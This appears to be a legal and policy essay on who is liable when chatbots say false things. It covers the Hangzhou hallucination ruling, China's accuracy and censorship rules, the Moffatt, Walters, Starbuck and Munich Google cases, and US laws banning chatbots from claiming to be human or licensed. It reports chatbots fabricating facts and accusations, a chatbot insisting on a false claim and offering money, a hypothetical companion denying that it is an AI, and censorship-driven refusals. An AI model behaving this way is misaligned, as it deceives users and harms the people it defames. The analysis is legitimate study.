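The first Chinese court to rule on a chatbot's hallucination treated accuracy as something a provider must make an effort to achieve. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes the case. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it again said the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it information from the university's website, it said it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company there for 9,999 yuan.

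(Chatbots have made other promises of this kind. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a security guard whose poetry a chatbot offered to sign for 100,000 yuan. It even proposed a date for the signing.)

The Hangzhou court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the chatbot's promise bound nobody because an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding declaration. The company had not used the chatbot to convey an offer of its own, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a promise that a program had generated at random. The Canadian tribunal in Moffatt's case also refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but it held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said about the airline's fares.

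The court judged the false information under the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code. Liang sought to hold the company liable for misleading him and making him miss an opportunity to apply. Because he alleged only financial loss, and no injury to his reputation or property, the falsehood was not unlawful in itself, and he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. The court refused to apply product liability, which requires no fault, because a general chatbot has no specific use against which to inspect its quality and its provider cannot foresee or control each answer. It also thought that information is not usually dangerous enough to justify liability without fault, which could hold back the industry.

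The court expected three things of the provider:

- Strict review to keep out content that the law prohibits.
- Prominent warnings that answers may be inaccurate, with more immediate warnings where important interests are at stake.
- Technical measures that are common in the industry to improve accuracy.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court counted the company's completed security assessment and filing in its favour. Liang's claim also failed because he offered no evidence of actual loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his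 application.

This standard is fairly lenient because the company had to reach only the market average, so an error that most chatbots make would be hard to challenge. The court also relied on warnings, although general warnings had only weak effects in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. The completed filing counted as evidence of care, which helped the company defend itself against a complaint about accuracy, even though the filing procedure barely tests accuracy. The full judgment was not public when King & Wood Mallesons wrote about it, so outsiders could not tell how closely the court had examined the company's technical measures.

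The result might differ where the stakes are higher. According to CTILS, the court would expect more of services in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. It remains unsettled what a provider would owe a vulnerable user who suffered real harm.

### Newer rules that affect false output

A second Hangzhou case shows that a company can be held liable for breaching its duty of care when it builds a tool to produce falsehoods. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that two AI providers had used AI to mass-produce fake endorsements for posting on a large social media platform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan. *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (EHangzhou, 2026) explains that the court found the companies had failed to take reasonable care in both the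 tool's purpose and the way they ran it. But this was an unfair competition case, so the court was protecting the platform's business interest in authentic posts, and misled shoppers received nothing.

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require providers to mark AI-generated content both visibly and in hidden data. These rules only require disclosure, so a false article with the right label complies with them.

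Penalties have also increased. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists amendments to the Cybersecurity Law from January 2026 that cover AI and allow fines of up to 10 million yuan. The Interim Measures refer to that law for their penalties, so AI providers could face larger fines than the 2023 draft would have imposed. The Cybersecurity Law mainly covers security and prohibited content, and these changes do not restore the requirement that output be true.

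### Accuracy beside political control

The first paragraph of Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as "fake and harmful information". The fifth paragraph requires services to improve accuracy. A false statement can therefore fall under either paragraph, depending on whether the authorities also consider it "harmful", a term the Measures do not define.

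The difference in strictness is large. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on Liang's case in 浙江法治报, describes the duty to keep out prohibited content as one of result. Once a system generates such content, the provider is at fault. For accuracy, he says, the provider owes only a duty of method, meaning reasonable care in light of the technology and the likely effects of the content. If he is right, China kept an output standard for prohibited content and gave it up for truth. (The standard's 90% pass rate doesn't contradict this. It sets a level for testing, and a company that meets it can still be at fault for a particular answer after release.)

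Researchers have found many signs of these political rules in Chinese models' answers. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere. They chose subjects that the government had censored on social media or blocked on Wikipedia, or that Human Rights Watch had covered. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more inaccurate statements. CEIAS puts their refusal rates at 30 to 60%, against 0 to 3% for the Western models. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets cannot fully explain it.

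Ignorance is not the main reason Chinese models refuse sensitive questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including some about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Chinese models refused even when asked neutrally what happened at Tiananmen Square, so provocative wording cannot have been the cause.

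The refusals also do not depend on whether a claim is false. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten models treated these claims much like other political topics, but the results for two Chinese developers partly reflected political censorship.

The pattern fits the government's concern with social mobilisation. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for whether the activity took place in China, abroad or in a fictional setting. Chinese models refused far more often when the setting was China. Refusals depended more on the potential for collective action than on criticism of the government, and the models often refused to help organise people even for peaceful activities that supported the government.

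Some of this filtering happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 with requests in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. The company's service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to smaller models trained on its output, which a filter on the company's servers could not explain.

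These studies cannot show how much the Interim Measures contribute. China censored the internet long before 2023, and censored text shapes any model that learns from it. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. A model can therefore pick up a political slant from its training text without its developer intending it.

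A narrow truthfulness standard would permit much of this censorship. A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen states nothing false, and Evans and colleagues' proposal would allow it to stay silent. Their standard could catch only inaccurate answers, and only if evaluators were free to call them inaccurate.

### Consumer protection or information control?

Some evidence supports reading the accuracy duty as consumer protection. Article 4 lists the duty with transparency, separately from the political prohibitions, and adjusts it to the type of service. The Standardization Administration of China is concerned with medical and financial errors, and counts unhelpful answers as failures. Liang's case was an ordinary dispute about a university, and the court decided it much as it might decide a complaint about careless advice. The limit on unnecessary refusals also helps users, because chatbots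 could otherwise avoid every difficult subject.

The bank of questions that a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass the test by having its chatbot refuse all of these. It also cannot let the chatbot give an answer that harms the national image. The easiest way to comply is to train the model to give acceptable answers, which in practice probably means answers close to the official account.

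The choice of which services to assess is stronger evidence of information control. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and a system does not qualify merely because its errors could injure someone. The standard lists "false and harmful information" alongside subversion as a breach of socialist core values. The Carnegie Endowment calls information control a central goal of China's AI rules, but also notes provisions that protect consumers and workers. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told DigiChina that keyword censorship would not work on chatbots, so regulators were pushing companies to align the models themselves.

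Each reading is right about a different part of the law. The accuracy duty in Article 4(5) mainly gives consumers weak protection, since courts require only reasonable care and nobody measures error rates. The ban on "fake and harmful information" is much better suited to information control, because it is stricter and lets the authorities decide which falsehoods are harmful. The April draft would have blurred this distinction by making every false statement a breach, so officials could have punished a politically unwelcome answer simply by calling it untrue. Any truth requirement carries this danger if its enforcers answer to the government.

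## Who is liable when an AI system says something false?

When a chatbot says something false, courts have held either a company or nobody responsible. The results vary mainly because different branches of law require claimants to prove different things. The Hangzhou court asked whether the provider had taken reasonable care and found that it had. Four cases from Canada, the United States and Germany show how widely the rulings can differ.

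| Case | False statement | Claim | Fault required | Disclaimers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (British Columbia, 2024) | Passengers can claim a bereavement fare after travelling | Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | None in evidence | Air Canada pays C$812.02 |
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia, 2025) | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | Defamation | Negligence, or knowledge or recklessness for a public figure | Counted strongly for OpenAI | OpenAI wins |
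| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware, 2026) | An activist faced accusations of rape and had a criminal record | Defamation | Knowledge or recklessness | Left for later | The case continues |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich, 2026) | The publishers ran subscription scams | Injury to a company's reputation | None, for an order to stop | Users' ability to check was no excuse | Google must stop; it announced an appeal |

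None of these is a strong precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to other private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called Moffatt's case a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The Delaware ruling only allows Starbuck to proceed with his claim, and the Munich order is provisional. Of the three court cases, only Walters's has reached judgment on a full record of evidence, and his claim was unusually weak.

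### Whose statement is it?

A company may argue that the false words were not its own. Air Canada made a crude version of this argument, and Google made a better one in Munich. German law does not normally hold a search engine responsible for the websites it lists. The search engine must act only when someone points out an obvious violation of their rights, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and no search engine could check every page. Google argued that the same rule covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results.

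The dispute began in January 2026 with two Google searches that paired the name of a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The summaries for both searches began with "Yes". According to one, the shop was known for dubious practices, lured people into subscriptions without their knowledge and kept changing its name. The first source listed in that summary was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

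The regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they evaluated the search results in new words and under new headings. They also listed warning signs, gave advice on what to do, and included claims found on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked each summary, at least by comparing it with those pages. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had little protection, since they could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the court's theory of liability as unusual and the falsehood as ordinary.

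A German court can order someone to stop such an injury whether or not they were at fault, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the order. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a strict output standard. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. But the order awards no damages and covers only particular statements about two companies.

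The court also refused two of the publishers' requests. It would not forbid the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it was false. It also would not forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which it regarded as at most a conclusion that readers might draw. German law forbids an implied claim only if it is factual and the text compels readers to infer it, so the prohibition would often not cover an AI system that misleads by suggestion.

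*German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal. Google says the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it does little to help the publisher. Moody points out that nobody can guarantee correct answers. He adds that Google could remove the summaries in Germany, whereas a chatbot company has no product without its generated answers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted by Moody, accepts that some AI services may become unprofitable, because he thinks a company should stand by what its systems say.

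American providers may have a similar defense in Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), discusses why the law does not protect content that an AI system generates. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's claim, and for the purposes of that request it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory.

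### What is a warning worth?

Warnings helped OpenAI most in the lawsuit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after more questions it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint contained no such accusation. Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and never published the story, but Walters still sued.

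The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds: the output was not defamatory, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover. The first ground depended heavily on who read the output. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit it was summarizing began. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it.

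Walters had anticipated this argument. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he called ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits to not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway. An analysis from AEI, an American think tank, defends the result because it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults. Walters seems right that a rumour with a caveat can still ruin someone. But Riehl had reason to think ChatGPT had made the story up on the spot, and a gossip's neighbours usually have no such reason.

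The ruling therefore leaves open what would happen with a reader who knew less. According to Goldman's blog, nobody could win a case of this kind if a general disclaimer were always enough. The Munich court took nearly the opposite view. Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared such users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that can stand by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also noted that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check it against every link.

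In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) declined to consider Google's disclaimers until evidence shows which users saw them and how they were worded. Adams also observed that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the falsehood, so a doubtful reader like Riehl would not necessarily defeat a claim there. Moffatt's case is little help on disclaimers because Air Canada never gave the tribunal a copy of the tariff terms that supposedly protected it.

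Courts may come to give warnings less weight. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects people to check less as they come to trust AI systems more, which would make it harder to argue that a reasonable user expects fiction. General warnings also did little in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, so a court that accepts them as a defence may be rewarding a precaution that protected very few people.

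### The problem of intent

US defamation law makes it especially hard for public figures to sue. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), they have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Georgia court treated Walters as a public figure because of his large radio audience. Google and Starbuck agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion, that Starbuck is also a public figure.

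The test assumes that somebody considered the statement before publishing it. At a newspaper, that might be a reporter who made up a quotation or an editor who ignored a warning. Nobody at OpenAI read the sentence about Walters before Riehl did. Its engineers knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts, but that is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. The Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be wrong.

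Under the rule that Adams applies, a claimant must eventually prove actual malice in the person or people responsible for the publication, and arguing that the company as a whole must have known is not enough. With a chatbot, those responsible could be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it despite its known errors, or the staff who handle complaints. Adams found hardly any case law on whose malice counts and did not settle the question, though she noted that building and running such a system is a team effort. If courts read the rule narrowly, a company that publishes millions of sentences without reading them could be safer from liability than a newspaper that checks everything it prints.

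The usual indirect evidence of malice also works badly for AI output. Courts can infer malice from a fabricated story, for instance, because a reporter who invents a source knows it does not exist. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented sources, and Adams counted this in Starbuck's favour at this early stage. But language models often invent sources in error, so an invented source is weak evidence of what anyone at Google knew.

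Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately designed its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence is the AI's own output, which included this claim and a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe the AI's output when it admits wrongdoing but disbelieve everything else it generated about him. Adams let the allegations stand because, before any evidence is in, a Delaware judge must ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing proof of malice. A model's account of its developers' motives should then carry very little weight, since the model generates it the same way it generated the accusations against him.

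### Ayres and Balkin's answer

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the people and organisations behind an AI program should be held to objective standards, which concern their conduct rather than their state of mind. They describe AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions. If liability depends on intention, a company can avoid it by using a program in place of an employee.

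The law can already hold people liable without proof of what they actually intended. It sometimes presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. It can also demand reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which applies even to a careful defendant. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin argue that the actual malice rule protects human freedom, because fear of a lawsuit could stop people from discussing public affairs. A program has no such freedom and feels no fear, so they compare a chatbot that defames someone to a badly designed product, and would use liability to make everyone in the chain of production reduce the risk.

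In Starbuck's case, this would mean asking what Google did to prevent false accusations of crime, which is easier than finding a malicious engineer. It would not have helped Walters. The Georgia court also considered ordinary negligence, and he lost because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. He mainly argued that releasing a system known to make errors is careless in itself. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake regardless of its precautions, which is strict liability.

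An objective standard thus needs a way to decide which precautions are reasonable. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts were "industry-leading", and the Georgia court gave weight to this testimony, which Walters did not rebut. A post on Goldman's blog questions whether industry practice is a good measure, because OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller companies may lack the money to keep up. Courts would also face expensive arguments about what the industry is and whether a defendant should have adopted some newer method. The Hangzhou court's reliance on measures common in the industry has the same weakness. A claimant would do better to name a specific precaution, as the Munich court did when it said that Google could compare a summary with its sources. A similar check might have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a complaint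 it had not opened.

The Constitution is also an obstacle, because the actual malice rule comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, and a state cannot simply replace it with a negligence rule for AI. Liability may also suppress accurate speech. A company that fears lawsuits may train its model to say nothing about living people, and voters would then lose accurate answers about politicians along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin's argument is more convincing for private individuals, because American law already allows many of them to sue for negligence and fewer people need information about them from a chatbot.

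Some critics may instead object that reasonable care is too lenient a standard. If a well-designed system falsely calls someone a rapist, that person suffers as much as the victim of a carelessly designed one, but would get no compensation under a negligence standard. Strict liability would compensate both, but it would also give providers a stronger incentive to make their systems withhold answers. The Munich approach lies in between, since it stops the falsehood without requiring proof of fault and leaves the question of compensation open.

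### What changes once a company knows

Once someone reports a particular falsehood, a court can judge the provider on its response. Notice also makes intent easier to establish, because a person may now know that the statement is false. American courts can treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice. Walters never made the retraction request that Georgia law requires, so he could not have claimed punitive damages in any case.

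Starbuck complained repeatedly. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. By his account, she wrote to him two months later that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that he was convicted of assault, took part in the 2021 Capitol riot and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg.

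Google publicly replied that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the dates. But the letters are not yet before the court, so we don't know which falsehoods they listed or whether they reached anyone who could act on them. If they contained only a general complaint that the AI lied about Starbuck, Google can argue that it still did not know about the shooting story.

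Lawyers for the Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address. They then used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court saw some merit in requiring Google to check a summary only after a complaint, but did not have to decide the point because Google had received one. It rejected Google's further argument that it had to act only if a violation was obvious.

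Correcting a generated falsehood is harder than deleting a web page. By the time of the hearing, Google's summaries had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still granted the order, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and its system might produce the old accusations again. Among the falsehoods Starbuck listed, a filter that blocked the story about his nanny would not have caught the one about his fictitious ex-wife.

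A provider could block everything about a person, as OpenAI offered to do for the public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. This might suit a private citizen like Holmen, but for a politician it would also remove true reports, and people with something to hide would soon complain about accurate answers. If deleting is always the safe response, a provider has little reason to investigate. Under a better rule, liability would depend on whether the provider compared the disputed answer with reliable sources within a reasonable time, and whether its remedy also covered obvious variations of that answer.

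### What liability misses

Lawsuits work best for large losses with an identifiable victim. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and recovered the C$650.88 difference plus interest and C$125 in fees. Few people would go to that trouble over a smaller sum. Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice about baggage costs 100,000 passengers C$20 each. Their combined loss is C$2 million, over 3,000 times Moffatt's, but probably none of them will sue. Some countries let people combine small claims into one case, but this is easier when everyone read the same advertisement than when each person got slightly different answers in a private conversation.

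Small audiences also make defamation harder to prove. In England a claimant must show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult if only one person saw the output and did not believe it. If a hundred users each saw a different false accusation against the same person, the victim would struggle to show how far any one accusation had spread.

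Many falsehoods are not about any particular person. Walters could sue because ChatGPT named him in its invented summary. If ChatGPT had instead misstated firearms law, Walters would have had no claim, and Riehl could have sued only if he had relied on the answer and suffered a loss as a result. Much of the careless speech that worries Wachter and colleagues is also about no one in particular, and it may never reach a court because nobody is entitled to sue.

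One successful claim can still help people who never sue. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which would protect later passengers, and Google's revised summary was available to anyone who searched for the publisher. But someone has to discover the falsehood first. Walters learned of the false statement about him because the journalist knew him through the foundation, and Holmen found the one about him by asking ChatGPT about himself. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and reads a false claim that she once stole from a client will probably just hire someone else. The applicant receives a rejection and has no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

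## Which particular lies by AI systems are already forbidden?

Legislators have begun to forbid a few specific lies by AI systems. In California, a chatbot may not pose as a licensed doctor. From January 2027, Washington State requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their companion chatbots (those that can sustain a relationship with the user) from claiming to be human. A regulator can act on such a lie without waiting for someone like Moffatt to discover it and prove a loss.

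Such bans can pass easily. California's rule on health care licences passed by votes of 79 to 0 and 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB489* (2025), and the California Assembly's committee analysis, *AB 489*, lists no opposition. By contrast, the Chinese government gave up its general truth requirement after three months, and New York's governor vetoed even a duty to warn that answers may be inaccurate.

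The main reason is that the company already knows the facts. Its chatbot is not a person and holds no medical licence, and this is true in every conversation. An inspector can find the lie by asking a few questions or searching a log for phrases such as "I'm a licensed therapist", without having to settle a disputed question about whether the claim is true. Users also lose very little, because a chatbot can stop claiming to have a licence and still give patients useful answers.

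Concern for children has also helped these bills win votes. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched a US Senate committee unanimously approve a chatbot bill in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Some of these votes might therefore have gone the same way if the bills had contained nothing about honesty.

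### Posing as a human

California passed the first state law on this subject in 2018, when the main worry was automated accounts on social media. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if the person using it also means to deceive someone about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law does not prohibit using a bot that poses as a human just to keep someone talking, or one whose user clearly discloses that it is a bot.

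Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law defines a bot as an online account that runs with little or no human involvement, and that it exempts the platforms that host such accounts. The law gives deceived people no right to sue, although a version of the article on Mondaq suggests that they might try California's unfair competition law. The intent requirement would make the law hard to apply if a language model said it was human without anyone having told it to. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

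California's next law, *CA SB243*, does not depend on intent. In force since January 2026, it requires the operator of a companion chatbot to display a notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not cover customer service bots, as the National Law Review points out, so Air Canada's chatbot would probably have been exempt.

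Other states soon followed. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists laws in 14 states that require some kinds of chatbot to disclose to every user that they are not human. Washington's law is among the stricter ones. It requires the notice in all contexts, even if the chatbot is obviously a machine, whereas California's uses a "reasonable person" test (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

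The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would apply to nearly every chatbot offered to the public, except those that can only discuss a narrow subject. It was awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

### Announcing "I am an AI" and not denying it

A duty to announce that a chatbot is an AI is different from a ban on denying it, and a company can satisfy one rule while breaking the other. Suppose a companion chatbot called Emma opens every conversation with a notice that it is an AI. When a user later asks whether that is true, Emma replies that the notice is a legal formality and that she is a woman typing from Ohio. The operator has met the duty to announce but broken the ban on denying. A chatbot that displays no notice but answers truthfully whenever anyone asks would breach the duty to announce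 without lying to anyone.

The duty to announce that a system is an AI is a disclosure duty, which a company can meet with a fixed line of text. A ban on denying it is closer to an output standard, because it applies to whatever the model generates later. The laws combine the two differently.

| Law | Systems covered | Duty to announce | Ban on denying | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2018) | Bots used to sell things or influence votes | None, but announcing removes liability | Only where there is intent to deceive | No right to sue under the law itself |
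| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | None | Private lawsuits |
| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | Companion chatbots | At the start and at least every three hours, or hourly for minors | Operator must take reasonable measures | Counts as an unfair or deceptive act; private lawsuits |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Nearly all public chatbots | At the start of each conversation | Company must program the chatbot not to | Up to $250,000 per violation |

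Under SB 243, Emma's operator could argue that it had done all the law required. A claimant might reply that a notice is no longer clear once the chatbot has contradicted it, but SB 243 does not separately ban the contradiction. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) does address it, requiring reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots "from claiming to be human, including when asked", and from producing "any output that refutes or conflicts with the disclosure". Because the bill requires only reasonable measures, a single denial would not by itself prove a breach. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026, and users will be able to sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

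The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, is stricter. It would require companies to program a chatbot to ensure that it "does not claim to be a human being or otherwise respond deceptively" when a user asks whether it is human. The original bill also required a reminder every 30 minutes. The committee removed the reminders but kept the ban, and it raised the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000. Keeping the ban rather than the reminders seems sensible, because a truthful answer reaches users when they want to know, whereas they may soon stop noticing a repeated banner.

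EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover search engine summaries and customer service tools. This is a serious objection to the bill's age-check requirements, because age checks cost money and collect personal data. It matters much less for the ban on claiming to be human, because there is no reason for a search summary to include that claim.

Some states go further and restrict what chatbots may tell minors about having feelings. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists claims of being sentient or human among the outputs that most of the new laws require operators to prevent. Everyone agrees that a chatbot is not human, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be sentient and how anyone would know. A legislature can still forbid the claim of sentience because it may make a lonely teenager more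 attached to the product, but that would be a rule about manipulation and would apply even if the claim were true.

### Role-play and human names

A human name is not a lie by itself, and it does not deceive a user who has just read that Emma is an AI. But a name, a photograph and a chatty style could together mislead a reasonable person, and SB 243 then requires the operator to display the notice. Washington requires the notice regardless, but it is harder to determine what Emma may say about herself. Saying "I'm Emma" does not conflict with the notice, but saying "I grew up in Ohio and my knees hurt when it rains" probably does, even without the word "human".

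Role-play is harder because the user has asked for the false statement. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1805, then asks, within the story, whether the captain is a man or a ghost. If the captain answers that he is a man, the chatbot has claimed to be human in answer to a question. Washington's law has no exception for role-play, so on a literal reading the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent that reply. A court could avoid this result by holding that a line in a story is not a claim, or that measures which spoil harmless fiction are not reasonable. The GUARD Act has no exception either, but if a court read "respond deceptively" as the test for all answers to that question, it might allow the captain's reply because the user knows who is writing his lines.

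A better rule would depend on whether the question is sincere. Anthropic's constitution takes this approach, forbidding Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. An AI playing a captain can then stay in character until the user steps outside the story and asks, "Wait, is there a real person writing this?" The weakness is that the model has to recognise when the user has stepped outside the story, and some users never make that clear. After months of conversation with a romantic companion, a person may ask "Are you real?" half playfully and half hoping that it is. Breaking character by mistake would only annoy them briefly, but a false denial could leave them believing the companion is a real person. When the user's sincerity is unclear, the sensible default is to treat the question as sincere, especially if it comes from a child.

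### Claiming a professional licence

Many jurisdictions already forbid unqualified people to call themselves doctors. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends such rules to AI, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes the bill as clarifying that the existing bans apply. The bill makes existing restrictions on professional titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase which "indicates or implies" that the system's advice "is being provided by a natural person in possession of the appropriate license".

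The law applies only to health care professions, so a chatbot that poses as a lawyer does not breach it. The relevant licensing board enforces the law and can seek a court order. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, which matters for a chatbot that repeats the same claim to thousands of people. Breaking the underlying rules on titles can also be a crime.

Unlike the 2018 bot law, AB 489 contains no general exemption for companies that disclose that the speaker is an AI, and its prohibition does not mention intent. If a companion chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed psychologist and makes up a licence number, the provider cannot avoid liability simply by calling the statement a hallucination. A ban on a specific claim can be this strict because the company knows in advance what it has to prevent.

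It is still somewhat unclear how far the law reaches. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *The AI Doctor Is Out*, thinks it covers a chatbot that says "I'm Dr. Smith", as well as professional vocabulary and even conversational tone. The law clearly covers the "Dr. Smith" claim. Tone is doubtful, since the law refers to terms, letters and phrases, and a chatbot can explain blood pressure in a calm voice without implying that a doctor is present. Fiction is easier to handle here than under Washington's law. A surgeon in a hospital drama that the user requested is not offering care. But if the user asks that character about their own chest pain and it answers as a surgeon, the chatbot is offering advice, and the title becomes a problem.

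The proposed GUARD Act would cover more professions. Under the bill, a chatbot "may not represent, directly or indirectly, that the chatbot is a licensed professional", and the bill's examples include therapists, lawyers and financial advisers. Tennessee has enacted a narrower ban on AI systems representing themselves as mental health professionals, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

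A chatbot barred from claiming to be a psychologist could drop the title and give the same advice, so some states regulate the activity itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) cites Illinois and Nevada, whose 2025 laws govern the use of AI in licensed mental health care. Such laws offer more protection against bad therapy, but they also require regulators to distinguish therapy from friendly conversation.

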